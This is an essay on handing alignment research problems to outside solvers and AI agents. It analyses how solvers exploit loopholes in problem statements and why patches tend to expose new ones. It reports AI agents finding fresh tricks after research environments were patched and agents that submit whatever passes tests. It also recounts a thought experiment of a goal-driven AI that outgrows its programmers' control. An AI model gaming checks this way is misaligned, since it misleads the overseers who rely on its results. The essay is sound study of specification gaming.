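# Researchers as Optimizers Against an Alignment Problem Statement, and Whether Closing Loopholes Converges

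## What it means to hand off an alignment problem

AI alignment is the field of research on making AI systems act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity "to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values, or norms", and notes that the humans may be developers, users, a community or society as a whole. The problem is still open. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), about resuming the leadership of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano writes, "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent." He expects developers to train increasingly powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed, or appear to succeed, at a task.

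Researchers work on alignment by dividing it into smaller problems, such as how to train a model not to flatter its users, or how a person can check the work of a system that knows more than they do. One person, the poser, writes down a smaller problem, and another person or an AI system, the solver, may then try to solve it. A problem is handed off when the solver works from the written version without the poser's full understanding of why the problem matters. An entrant in a prize competition is a better example of a solver in this position than a doctoral student who shares an office with the poser, because the student can ask what the poser meant and will pick up most of that understanding in conversation anyway.

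### Why posers hand problems off

The most obvious reason to hand off an alignment problem is that there are few alignment researchers. In 2025, perhaps 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at organisations devoted to it, not counting many academics who study it under other names. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that learning how to safely build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could take an enormous amount of work, and that there may be little time for it.

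Many capable people work outside the field, and some of them want to help. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund's first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 60 won grants. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour, and a Stanford team that wants to make the outcome of AI training easier to predict. These figures show interest in the work, but they don't yet show that outsiders solve the problems.

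To attract such people, the institute divided its agenda into questions for separate disciplines. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* advises readers to click ahead to their own specialism "rather than reading linearly". This is a sensible way to recruit an economist, but the economist may never read the rest of the agenda. UK AISI partly addressed this later, when its staff worked with the 101 shortlisted applicants to sharpen their "theory of change", their account of how the research would help.

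The newest solvers are AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools and pursue a goal over many steps with little or no human oversight. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the company hands problems to agents because human researchers are the bottleneck on alignment progress, and every well-specified problem an agent takes over frees a person for the vaguer, riskier ones that need human judgment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that one of their agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine what the agents find.

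This arrangement leaves the poser with the hard job of choosing what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects agents to become good at finding training methods that raise a given test score, but he does not count designing the test as part of that work. He argues that choosing what to measure is conceptual research, which is often the hardest part of an empirical project and is difficult to automate because there is no clear signal of progress. Wen and colleagues likewise expect the bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. If they are right, the value of the agents' work depends heavily on the poser's problem statement.

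### The statement and its purpose

A problem statement is the text, formula or metric someone uses to accept or reject a proposed solution. The purpose is the poser's reason for posing the problem, and the statement is meant to capture that reason.

The research group Epoch AI maintains *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a collection of unsolved math problems for AI systems. According to the call for contributors on 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education site, mathematicians submit each problem with a write-up of its history and significance, a precise statement for the AI systems, and a computer program, called the verifier, that evaluates candidate solutions. The verifier determines whether a solution is accepted, but it contains nothing about why the problem matters.

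In alignment, the purpose of a problem is usually clear before anyone can state the problem precisely. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University who advises the Alignment Project, says on the fund's UK AISI website that the general goals of alignment "may be simple to state", but that making them concrete will take much more research. One of the fund's two headline questions is how to design AI systems that do not attempt actions that endanger collective security. The purpose of that question is clear, but no text specifies what would count as an answer, so expert reviewers have to judge each proposal. A poser who wants to hand a problem to a stranger, or to an agent working unsupervised, needs a more precise statement.

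Once there is a tight statement, it sorts every possible solution into those that satisfy it and those that don't. The purpose sorts them too, and the two sortings rarely agree everywhere. An intended solution satisfies the statement and serves the purpose. An unintended solution satisfies the statement only. (The opposite mismatch also occurs, when the statement rules out something that would have served the purpose perfectly well. That wastes good work, but it does not leave the poser believing that a problem is solved when it isn't.)

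A problem statement is either pass-or-fail or scored. A pass-or-fail statement sets conditions that a solution must meet, such as proving a given theorem or providing an algorithm with a list of required properties. A scored statement gives a metric to raise.

Wen and colleagues used a scored problem. They wanted to learn how humans might supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. Since such systems are not available to practise on, they took two small language models and had the weaker one teach the stronger. The metric, "performance gap recovered", is 0 when the student does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 when it does as well as it would have after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the student could reach 80% if trained on correct answers. A training method that brings the student to 70% using only the teacher's labels has recovered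 half the gap and scores 0.5. This setup already leaves out much of the original purpose, because it substitutes two small models for a person and a superhuman machine, and a few sets of questions for everything the person might need to supervise.

The two kinds can also appear together. Chen and colleagues asked agents to train away misbehaviours such as deception and flattery, one at a time. For each misbehaviour, the researchers chose three to five benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) and measured how far a method moved the model from its untrained result towards a perfect one, as a fraction of that distance. The score was the geometric mean of those fractions, so a method that made no improvement on one benchmark scored zero, even if it improved on the others. The researchers also set a pass-or-fail condition, under which a separate evaluator disqualified any method, whatever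 its score, that left the model measurably worse at general tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

Pass-or-fail and scored problem statements can go wrong in different ways. Under a pass-or-fail statement, the solver can stop at the first solution that passes, so the easiest solution the conditions allow matters most. Under a scored statement, a solver with a good method still has a reason to look for a higher score until it reaches the maximum. The failure can also be partial, because a method may be partly a real improvement and partly a quirk of the test, and a single score does not separate the two.

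### Proxies, loopholes and patches

The remaining terms are easiest to explain with an example from outside AI. The owner of a car dealership wants the business to prosper for many years. No one can measure that at the end of the month, so the owner pays the sales staff a bonus for every car they sell. The number of cars sold is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants.

It was a reasonable choice, because months with many sales had generally been good months. Then the staff started selling cars at a loss. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone tries to use them for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A proxy and its goal are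 correlated across the options people ordinarily choose. Selecting hard for the proxy shifts the choice towards options people don't ordinarily choose, where the correlation may not hold.

The slogan overstates how far the proxy and the goal diverge, since plenty of bonuses do sell cars at a profit. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) grant that an AI system trained on an imperfect objective may behave roughly as intended in many situations. But they worry about what they call the strong Goodhart regime, in which further gains on the proxy come with losses on the real goal, possibly without limit. They argue that this regime is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because milder outcomes require narrow conditions, and that no one can tell in advance where it begins. Their argument is about training general-purpose AI, so it does not settle which regime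 a written research problem falls into. Cotton-Barratt makes a more modest claim that is closer to the present subject. He argues that if people are better at devising good training procedures than at measuring alignment, optimizing the best available alignment metrics might leave systems worse aligned than following the best-guess procedure would.

Both claims depend on optimization pressure, which is how strongly a search selects for whatever meets a criterion. Basing a salesperson's whole salary on the number of cars sold puts far more pressure on that number than a bonus of five pounds a car. In research, pressure grows with the number of candidates a solver tries before keeping the best, and it can distort a result even when no one exploits anything. Chen and colleagues caution that the figure for their agents' best method is the highest of roughly 150 noisy measurements and is probably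 too high for that reason alone.

A loophole is a feature of the statement that lets an unintended solution through. In the bonus rule, the loophole is that cars count regardless of their sale price. A patch is a change to the statement that excludes an unintended solution after someone has found it. For example, the owner might announce that from now on only cars sold above cost will count.

People who train AI systems already use much of this vocabulary. During training, a formula called a reward function scores what the model does. *Outer Alignment*, by markovial, Pace and Dakara, describes the task of writing a reward function that captures what people want and has no "exploitable loopholes". Bengio and colleagues call the corresponding failure goal misspecification, meaning that the objective the developer specified is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The model finds this gap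 during training. When someone hands off a research problem, the researcher is in the model's position and the problem statement serves as the reward function.

### A model that never states a falsehood

In a hypothetical example, a poser worries that people will come to depend on AI systems that mislead them, and wants a model whose statements they can rely on. The poser writes a problem statement asking outside researchers to find a training method after which a model never states a falsehood.

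This pass-or-fail statement looks strict because "never" rules out a model that is accurate only most of the time. A solver who takes the problem as intended faces years of work on what models know, how they express doubt, and why they sometimes assert things they have the information to reject.

Another solver submits a method that takes an afternoon. It rewards the model for empty replies and penalises all others, until the model never says anything. The condition applies to every statement the model makes, so it is vacuously true of a model that makes none. Scoring methods by false statements per thousand questions would not have prevented this, because a silent model would get zero, the best possible score.

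The solver's method does exactly what the problem statement requires, and the solver has presented it honestly and without mistakes. The argument that it meets the requirements is shorter and more certain than any such argument about an ordinary talking model could be. The poser will still reject the method, but on grounds outside the statement, because the poser never wrote there that people should be able to rely on the model for answers.

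The silent model is a caricature, and perhaps no serious researcher would submit it, since anyone who understood the worry would see at once that it doesn't help. The first question is therefore whether real solvers, human or AI, exploit loopholes in the wording of a problem like this, or mostly work towards what the poser meant. The second is whether the poser can ever finish repairing the wording. When Wen and colleagues patched their research environment against the tricks their agents had found, the agents found others.

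## The argument that a solver presses on the wording

Tricks that reappear after a patch might be bad luck, or the habit of one AI model. There is also an argument that a poser should expect them from almost anyone who works from the written text:

1. Some solutions satisfy the problem statement without serving its purpose.
2. The solver searches for something that satisfies the statement.
3. Unintended solutions are often easier to find than intended ones.
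4. So the first solution the solver finds is often unintended.

The argument applies regardless of the solver's motives, whether they want to help or to win the prize money, as long as they use the text of the problem statement to guide their search.

Economists have long accepted a version of the first premise. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the reward function of an AI system to a contract. An order for 100 pounds of peas at $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify that the buyer owes nothing if the peas arrive rotten. People who write contracts can't foresee every case, leave some cases out to save effort, and omit conditions that no court could verify. The paper concludes that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Posers of alignment problems face the same difficulties, and verification is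 probably the worst of them, because no referee can directly check that people will be able to rely on a model. The premise does fail for problems whose wording fully captures what the poser wants, as when a mathematician only wants to know whether a formula holds for every prime number.

The second premise might not hold for a thoughtful researcher, since someone who understands the problem's purpose can discard an unintended solution before submitting it. The third premise is an empirical claim and needs the most evidence.

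### Whether unintended solutions are easier to find

One could support the third premise by counting. An unintended solution has to meet fewer conditions than an intended one, so there are usually many more unintended solutions.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this form of reasoning in a different dispute, about whether training will produce AI systems that scheme against their developers. One of their counterexamples is a neural network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. Almost every possible table of answers that agrees with those 992 is wrong about most other sums, so a counting argument implies that the network will memorise its examples and fail on new ones. In practice, such networks get new sums right. They also cite experimenters who deliberately produced networks that were nearly perfect on their training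 examples and no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training did not find these bad networks, even though they often lay close to the good ones it does find.

The post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how one picks the chord. The post still treats counts as some evidence, but weaker evidence the further they are from the process that does the picking. The relevant quantity for a research problem is therefore how often the solver's search arrives at each kind of solution.

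Researchers have measured something close to this in automated program repair. A repair tool takes a program with a bug and a set of tests, tries many small edits, and returns one that passes every test. The tests correspond to the problem statement, and the purpose is a working program. Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined two such tools, SPR and Prophet, on 69 real bugs in eight open-source applications. When the tools could reach a correct edit, there was usually only one. Wrong edits that passed every test were typically hundreds of times as common as correct ones, and sometimes a thousand times. For php, which had about ten times as many tests as any other program, they were only tens of times as common.

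Earlier tools searched no better than at random. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study of three such tools in which 92% to 98% of the test-passing edits were wrong, and another in which 73% to 81% were wrong on two benchmarks. According to Long and Rinard, most of the edits from the earlier tools deleted functionality. Deleting a feature prevents it from failing, in the same way that never speaking prevents a model from stating a falsehood.

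SPR and Prophet did far better than the counts suggest. They could reach a correct edit for 19 of the bugs, and the first edit to pass the tests was correct for 11 of these with SPR and for 15 with Prophet. Both tools used information from outside the tests to decide which edits to try first. SPR used hand-written rules, and Prophet learned from successful human fixes. So Belrose and Pope are right that abundance alone doesn't determine what a search will find.

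Two other results from the same study are less comforting. When Long and Rinard let the tools consider more kinds of edit, the tools could reach correct edits for more bugs but often found fewer of them, partly because testing took longer and partly because wrong edits passed the tests first. For the other 50 bugs, the original tools could not reach any correct edit, so any edit that passed was wrong. An alignment problem that nobody yet knows how to solve may resemble those 50 bugs more than the 19.

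Today's AI agents have much more programming knowledge than Prophet had. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI agents. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests. This figure includes METR's adjustment for inconsistency among the reviewers, who accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written changes that the projects had merged.

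Half overestimates how often the agents missed the purpose, because many of the rejections were for untidy code. The agents also had only one attempt, and the newest model in the sample is now more than a year old. The study supports "often" in the third premise, but nothing close to "nearly always".

### The odds for the first solution

Under a pass-or-fail statement, the outcome depends on which kind of solution turns up sooner. Suppose that unintended solutions turn up at random at an average rate of *u* a year, and intended ones independently at a rate of *i* a year. In any short stretch of time, the chances of finding one or the other are in the ratio *u* to *i*. Whenever the first solution arrives, the probability that it is unintended is therefore

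*u* / (*u* + *i*).

As an illustration, if *u* is 9 and *i* is 1, the first solution has a 90% chance of being unintended and arrives after about five weeks on average. Ten solvers of the same kind multiply both rates by ten, so the first solution arrives in less than four days on average, but the chance that it is unintended is still 90%. Recruiting more solvers brings an answer sooner without making it more likely to be the one the poser wanted.

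A solver who understands the purpose well enough to recognise and discard nine in ten unintended finds lowers *u* from 9 to 0.9, which reduces the probability to 0.9/1.9, or about 47%. That is a large improvement, but the probability is still nearly one half, and the average wait grows to about six months. To bring the probability down to 10%, the solver would have to discard 80 of every 81 unintended finds.

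The formula assumes that the rates stay constant, which favors the poser if easy solutions tend to come early. It also covers only the first solution found. What happens after the poser patches the statement depends on how many loopholes remain.

### What high scores select for

When a problem statement scores solutions, the solver instead searches near the top of the scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, coined the term "Goodhart's curse" for what tends to happen there.

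Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on an explanatory website, introduces the idea with an auction. An item is worth $10 to everyone, and each bidder offers $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be negative as positive. No bidder is biased, but the winner has probably bid too much, because the highest bid is likely to have a positive error. Similarly, someone who estimates the value of several actions and takes the one that looks best has probably overestimated its value.

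The problem gets worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. In another of Arbital's examples, five actions are really worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions are really worth minus $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, and its estimated value will typically be around $100.

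A search for high values of a proxy also tends to end up where the proxy overstates the true value, even if the searcher isn't an "evil genie" looking for a way to cheat. So Chen and colleagues thought the best of their agents' roughly 150 noisy scores was probably too high.

The curse isn't always harmful. The alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant pointed out that if score and quality follow a joint bell curve and are positively correlated, the highest scorer is still the best choice. It will probably be worse than its score suggests, but very good. Arbital concedes that no one had convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse.

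In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas and Kwa (2023) give conditions for a simple case in which a candidate's score is its real quality *V* plus an independent error *X*. They ask what happens to the candidate's expected quality as the required score rises without limit.

Whether harder selection keeps finding better candidates depends on how common enormous errors are. In a bell curve, extreme values become rare very quickly. Of all the values at least four standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are also five above. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the most likely way to reach an extreme score is to have a good deal of each, so harder selection keeps finding better candidates. In heavy-tailed distributions, enormous values are rare but not vanishingly rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has sufficiently lighter tails, the most likely way to reach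 an extreme score is to combine ordinary quality with one enormous error. Expected quality may rise at first, but it eventually falls back to the average of all candidates.

Thomas and Kwa apply this to people rating AI-written plans for solving alignment. In their model, selecting strongly for high ratings is safe only if raters very rarely make enormous mistakes, or if enormously good plans are about as common as enormous mistakes. They admit that the independence assumption is unrealistic, because elaborate plans are probably harder to rate and have larger effects. Without independence, the selected plan can be worse than a random one.

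A score can also go wrong by leaving something out. The philosopher Sven Neth studies this case in *Against Proxy Optimization*, using a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the score covers only some of the features that matter. In this model, maximising the score drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because any resources used on those features could have raised the score instead.

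In Neth's numerical example, true value is *x* + *y*, and the limit on resources is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20. The best outcome has *x* and *y* both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Someone who maximises *x* alone ends at *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, for a total of 4.25. That is a loss if both features started at 3, but a slight gain if both started at 2, so optimising a bad proxy can still improve on a poor starting point. Neth's result also concerns only the long run, so a poser can't use it to predict whether the tenth improvement in score or the thousandth will be the first to do harm.

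### How a researcher differs from a reward-driven agent

All these models treat the solver as a search process, which leaves out a good deal of what human researchers do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference with an example from earlier work on AI accidents. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because only boxes affect the reward. A human mover with the same written terms walks around the vase, because her contract also includes implied terms. She knows that people don't want their vases broken, and if she broke one, she might have to pay for it or lose future work, and she would feel ashamed.

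A researcher works under implied terms too. Her colleagues would laugh at her if she submitted the silent model. If the problem's wording puzzled her, she could write to the person who posed it and ask.

Software developers rely heavily on such conversations. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* traces some flaws in coding benchmarks to their source material, which open-source contributors wrote for one another, often during long exchanges. When someone turns this material into standalone tasks, the problem description, the accepted code and the tests do not always match. A research problem loses the same kind of context when someone hands it off.

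The way the poser pays also affects how far implied terms restrain a researcher. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom that rewarding the easily measured part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. It may therefore be better to pay teachers a fixed salary than by their students' test scores. A salaried researcher in the poser's own group is like the teacher on a fixed salary, while a prize entrant is closer to the teacher paid by test scores and may lose money by discarding a solution that the judges would have accepted.

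Competition can undo much of the benefit of careful solvers. Suppose ten entrants work at the illustrative rates above, and each discards nine in ten of the unintended solutions they find. The first submission is unintended 47% of the time. If one of the ten discards nothing, the figure rises to 63%, because that entrant submits 9 unintended solutions a year while the other nine together submit 8.1. The careless entrant may be sincere and not have understood what the problem was for.

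Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a computer model of a slower kind of selection. Laboratories in the model differ in their methods, and the ones that publish most pass their methods on to more new laboratories. The modelled scientists have "the utmost integrity" and never cheat, but their methods still get worse and false discoveries become more common. Replicating earlier results slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

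As real-world evidence, Smaldino and McElreath point to statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect that exists. Across 44 reviews of social and behavioural research published between 1960 and 2011, average power to detect small effects was only 0.24. It showed no sign of rising, despite decades of appeals for larger studies. This fits their model, though it doesn't rule out other reasons for bad habits to persist.

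Leibel (2026), in *More Papers, Not More Output*, also casts doubt on the assumption that scientists under pressure now produce more papers each. In the records of more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions, recent cohorts appear on more papers than earlier ones, but they work in larger teams, and their output is flat or falling when credit for each paper is divided among its co-authors. For example, ten people who each write one paper alone can list one each, but if they put five names on each of those ten papers, they can list five each on average.

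Longer publication lists are therefore poor evidence that researchers are cutting corners. They may still be partly a response to the metric, since a career system that rewards long lists also rewards co-authorship. But Leibel gives other reasons for larger teams, including more demanding research and easier communication.

John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) uses two imaginary newcomers to describe selection among alignment researchers. Alice spends a few months on a hard problem, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another kind of work. Bob chooses an easier problem, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Neither is dishonest, but over time the field fills up with people like Bob.

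Wentworth assumes that this has happened, but a reviewer of the essay objects that much of the work it criticises reflects sensible choices about where progress is possible. The essay is also mainly about which problems people choose, and only indirectly about how they solve them. The same selection could still operate on a single problem handed to others, because whoever poses it hears mostly from solvers who made progress, and progress is easier with a loophole.

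### Which differences apply to AI solvers

The robot in the vase example did not know what a vase was. A language model has read about vases, contracts and professional disgrace, and it can explain why a silent model would help nobody. In that respect it is closer to the human mover. Whether an agent uses this knowledge to discard solutions depends on its training. An agent rewarded in training only for passing tests may be able to describe a problem's purpose well and still submit whatever passes.

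Agents can also ask questions if the poser lets them and someone is there to answer. But posers use agents partly to save human time, and an agent working overnight will run into ambiguities when nobody is awake to resolve them. The agents in METR's study received no comments from reviewers. METR thinks better prompting and other help could probably fix many of the remaining problems with code quality.

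Of these restraints, reputation carries over least to AI models. A mover who breaks vases may find it hard to get work, but a new run of a model usually starts with no memory of earlier runs. The developer can lose customers, and it can train the model against bad behaviour, but only if someone has noticed that behaviour.

But selection can be much faster with AI agents. Scientific methods spread over years, as students graduate and found their own laboratories. A poser can start a hundred copies of an agent in an afternoon and keep the result with the highest score. The copies are also less independent than a hundred people. If one copy mistakes an unintended solution for a real one, the others are likely to make the same mistake, so asking them to check each other's work may not help much.

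## Why closing one loophole tends to expose the next

The obvious fix for the poser who received the silent model is to require a reply to every question. The solver keeps the same training setup but rewards the word "perhaps" instead of an empty reply. The new model answers "perhaps" whether someone asks for the capital of France or the safe dose of a medicine, and it still never states a falsehood.

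So the person posing the problem also bans vagueness by requiring every reply to make a definite assertion. The next model asserts only what is trivially true. When someone asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, it replies that they either are or aren't.

The ban on vagueness also excludes some solutions the poser wanted, without getting rid of the unintended ones. A model of the intended kind would sometimes reply that the evidence is unclear, because sometimes it is, and the statement now rules that model out.

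Each of these submissions slightly modifies the one before. Yudkowsky calls such a solution the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the option most similar to the forbidden one among those the prohibition does not cover. He developed the idea for AI systems that pursue goals, so it needs some adapting before it applies to researchers working from a written problem statement.

### Patching an AI that produces happiness

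Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents the argument through an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. The article assumes that the programmers have successfully given the AI this goal, see its plans before it acts, and can edit the goal whenever they like for most of the story. At first the AI organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Then the programmers make it more capable, and it starts to consider new options.

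| The AI plans to | The programmers then penalise |
|---|---|
| give people heroin | the AI giving people heroin |
| give people cocaine | the AI giving people any drug on the current list of prohibited drugs |
| invent a happiness drug that isn't on the list | the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people |
| build a separate machine to give people heroin | machines in general forcing heroin on people |
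| pay humans to give people heroin | anyone giving people such drugs against their will, with an exception for the better parts of psychiatric hospitals |
| run advertisements for heroin | AIs persuading people to use drugs |

After the last patch, the AI goes back to helping landladies, and all seems well. But it keeps getting more capable, until the programmers can no longer change its goal if it resists. It then finds that it could alter human brains so that they produce extreme amounts of their own opiates.

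Suppose that giving people heroin is worth 90 points to an AI, giving them cocaine 89, and taking out the rubbish 5. A 100-point penalty on heroin lowers its score to −10 and leaves the other scores unchanged. If the AI hasn't thought of cocaine yet, it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the patch appears to have worked. Once it thinks of cocaine, that becomes its best option. Cocaine scores highly for the same reason heroin did, and more generally, the options closest to a forbidden one tend to share whatever made it attractive.

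In a handed-off problem, new options appear because solvers keep looking, more solvers join, or a developer releases a better AI model. A patch that held for a year against human entrants might fail the week such a model comes out. Solvers also have a practical reason to keep the next solution close to the last one, because they can reuse most of the work.

The poser normally has an advantage over the programmers in Yudkowsky's story, because no solver can stop the poser from editing the problem statement. Yudkowsky grants that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users and letting them edit its goal, though he wouldn't want to rely on that. The danger for the poser is accepting an unintended solution and no longer editing.

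In the comments on Arbital, Christiano agrees with most of the argument but takes it as a reason not to build such an AI. He thinks that maximising an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions looks "totally doomed", and that reasonable developers will mostly explore other designs. Yudkowsky suspects that those designs would end up maximising something too. Whoever is right about AI design, someone who poses a written problem has less room to avoid the difficulty, because fixed acceptance conditions are an explicit goal and every patch adds an exception.

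### When to expect the pattern

Yudkowsky does not claim that patching always fails. He expects the pattern under three preconditions, and two simple games show what happens without them.

Closing one loophole tends to expose the next only if the solver keeps searching by the criterion that led to the forbidden option. The happiness AI still maximizes happiness after the programmers rule out heroin. Likewise, a solver may still look for whatever the text accepts after the poser rules out silence. This closely describes an AI agent whose only reward is its score, but it may not describe a person, because a patch is also a hint. Someone who has submitted a silent model and then reads that the model must reply to every question can guess what the poser cares about and start looking for that instead. A language model can make the same guess, though it may not act on it. A newcomer who sees only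 the latest version of the text gets less of a hint, so posers have a reason to publish rejected solutions alongside the rules.

Another precondition is that the domain is too complicated for anyone to list the relevant alternatives. A related glossary entry, *Rich domain*, defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence if people cannot find all the best strategies in it and cannot easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. Tic-tac-toe, as a purely logical game, is not rich. A programmer who makes an agent hate playing in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them is nearly equivalent to the centre.

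When real people play a game, they have options outside its rules. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that a chess player could bribe the opponent with candy, drug them, or switch the pieces while they look away. Most alignment problems are rich in the same way, because nobody can list every method of training a language model. But someone who poses the narrower problem of finding the best of forty settings for one existing method can try all forty.

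The remaining precondition is that nobody has completely specified what they value in the domain. Chess as a logical game doesn't meet this precondition. It is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but they can say exactly which final positions count as wins. A programmer who gives a chess program that definition doesn't need to keep adding patches about good play.

Yudkowsky adds a qualification about bad players. If an early chess program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, banning that move might lead it to throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason. An incompetent mathematician could similarly send in one faulty proof after another, but whoever posed a well-stated theorem can reject them all by the same rule, without patching the theorem.

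The poser who wants a model that doesn't mislead people has no such rule. Yudkowsky gives the example of "poisonous", a simple word for an extremely complicated boundary among possible molecules. "Misleading" is similar. It seems like a short instruction because the listener already knows so much about people, and a few labelled examples are unlikely to convey all of that knowledge.

Of the three preconditions, only the persistence of the criterion depends on the solver. The other two are properties of the problem, and a typical alignment problem has both.

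Yudkowsky also compares the pattern to how businesses respond when a government outlaws a profitable practice: they often adopt a similar one that barely complies. He warns that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, and he limits the comparison to people who expect no legal or social penalty for following the letter of the law while ignoring its spirit. The comparison therefore suits an anonymous prize entrant better than a researcher with a reputation to protect.

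### Two war-game tournaments

A more detailed case comes from a war game. In the early 1980s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat used his program EURISKO to enter a national tournament in which each player designed a fleet of futuristic warships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits. More than 100 pages of rules governed the designs. In *Nature of Heuristics III*, Lenat describes how the program altered a starting fleet, ran simulated battles, and drew general design rules from the winners. Every morning he discarded the design rules he thought were bad, and he gives himself about 60% of the credit for the result.

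Most players in 1981 brought around 20 large ships. EURISKO's fleet had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, and it won. The design exploited quirks of the rulebook that had little to do with naval warfare. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so after the first hit they still had 100 and could fight as before. Another entrant, with a similar but less extreme fleet, came second.

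The organisers were unhappy that such a bizarre fleet had won, so they changed the rules. Among other changes, they banned repairs to damaged ships, which made one of EURISKO's special designs nearly useless. The program then produced a new fleet for 1982 and won again. Lenat reports that the changes had created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility.

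This domain was rich, with about 50 adjustable features on every ship, and as formal as chess. But while chess players accept any legal win, the organisers wanted more than a legal fleet, and their rules didn't fully capture what they wanted.

The case fits the word "nearest" less well. The 1981 fleet was slow and armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. Many of the program's specific designs had become illegal or useless, but most of its general lessons still applied, such as choosing nearly but not quite extreme values. So a solver who has become good at finding loopholes may not need the next one to be close to the last. Two tournaments are a small sample, and Lenat openly wanted to win, so he was a determined solver rather than a typical one.

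### Permitting instead of forbidding

Yudkowsky suggests permitting only options that resemble known good ones, instead of starting with everything imaginable and subtracting the bad options. A conservative category is a simple rule that admits as little as possible. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* gives the example of a category that includes 3, 5, 13 and 19 but not 4, 14 or 28. "All odd numbers" fits these examples, but it also admits −1 and 9^999. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" fits them too, and admits only three further numbers. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits nothing new, so it is useless for finding another example.

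The page then gives the example of asking an AI for a burrito after showing it five burritos and five other objects. If the AI learns the simplest rule that separates them, it may produce a burrito containing botulinum toxin. Adding a burrito with botulinum toxin to the bad examples may not teach it to avoid ricin. A conservative rule could exclude both poisons, even if nobody had thought of either, because none of the five good burritos was poisonous.

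In the running example, the poser could collect several hundred good answers from reference librarians and accept only models whose replies resemble them. This restriction excludes silence, "perhaps" and trivialities at once, since no good librarian answers that way. It also leaves the solver free to invent a new training method, because it applies only to the model's replies.

Research needs that freedom. An unsolved problem has no past successes, so the poser can't require methods to resemble them. Conservative categories therefore suit problems where people know what a good result looks like but not how to get it. They help much less when the result would be unfamiliar, such as a way to supervise a system with more knowledge than its supervisors. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI could flag unusual steps in its plans for a person to check. Solvers could do the same with unusual proposals,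 though checking them would take the poser's time.

Arbital concedes that strong optimization pressure might find a dangerous option even inside a conservative category. Suppose nobody in a clinical trial took the two medicines together, and the model replies that nobody in the trial died after taking them together. The reply is true, specific and written like a librarian's, but it is badly misleading. Whether the rule excludes it depends on how the poser measures resemblance, and a simple measure would be another proxy.

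Christiano (2016) objects that the learner can handle this kind of caution itself. If a judge can reliably recognise a good burrito, a learner rewarded by that judge has a strong incentive to make only things that are definitely burritos. He would therefore focus on building the judge, which might need to be only modestly more powerful than the producer. A judge that evaluates 1% of the burritos can use fifty times the producer's resources on each one. Yudkowsky replies by asking about tampering with the judge and about poisons its builders didn't know of.

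Christiano's point carries over well to research. A solver who loses time or money with every rejection will prefer solutions that the poser is sure to accept, even if the problem statement doesn't ask for caution. But this only works if the reviewer can tell a real solution from one that exploits a loophole.

### Learning the rule behind the patches

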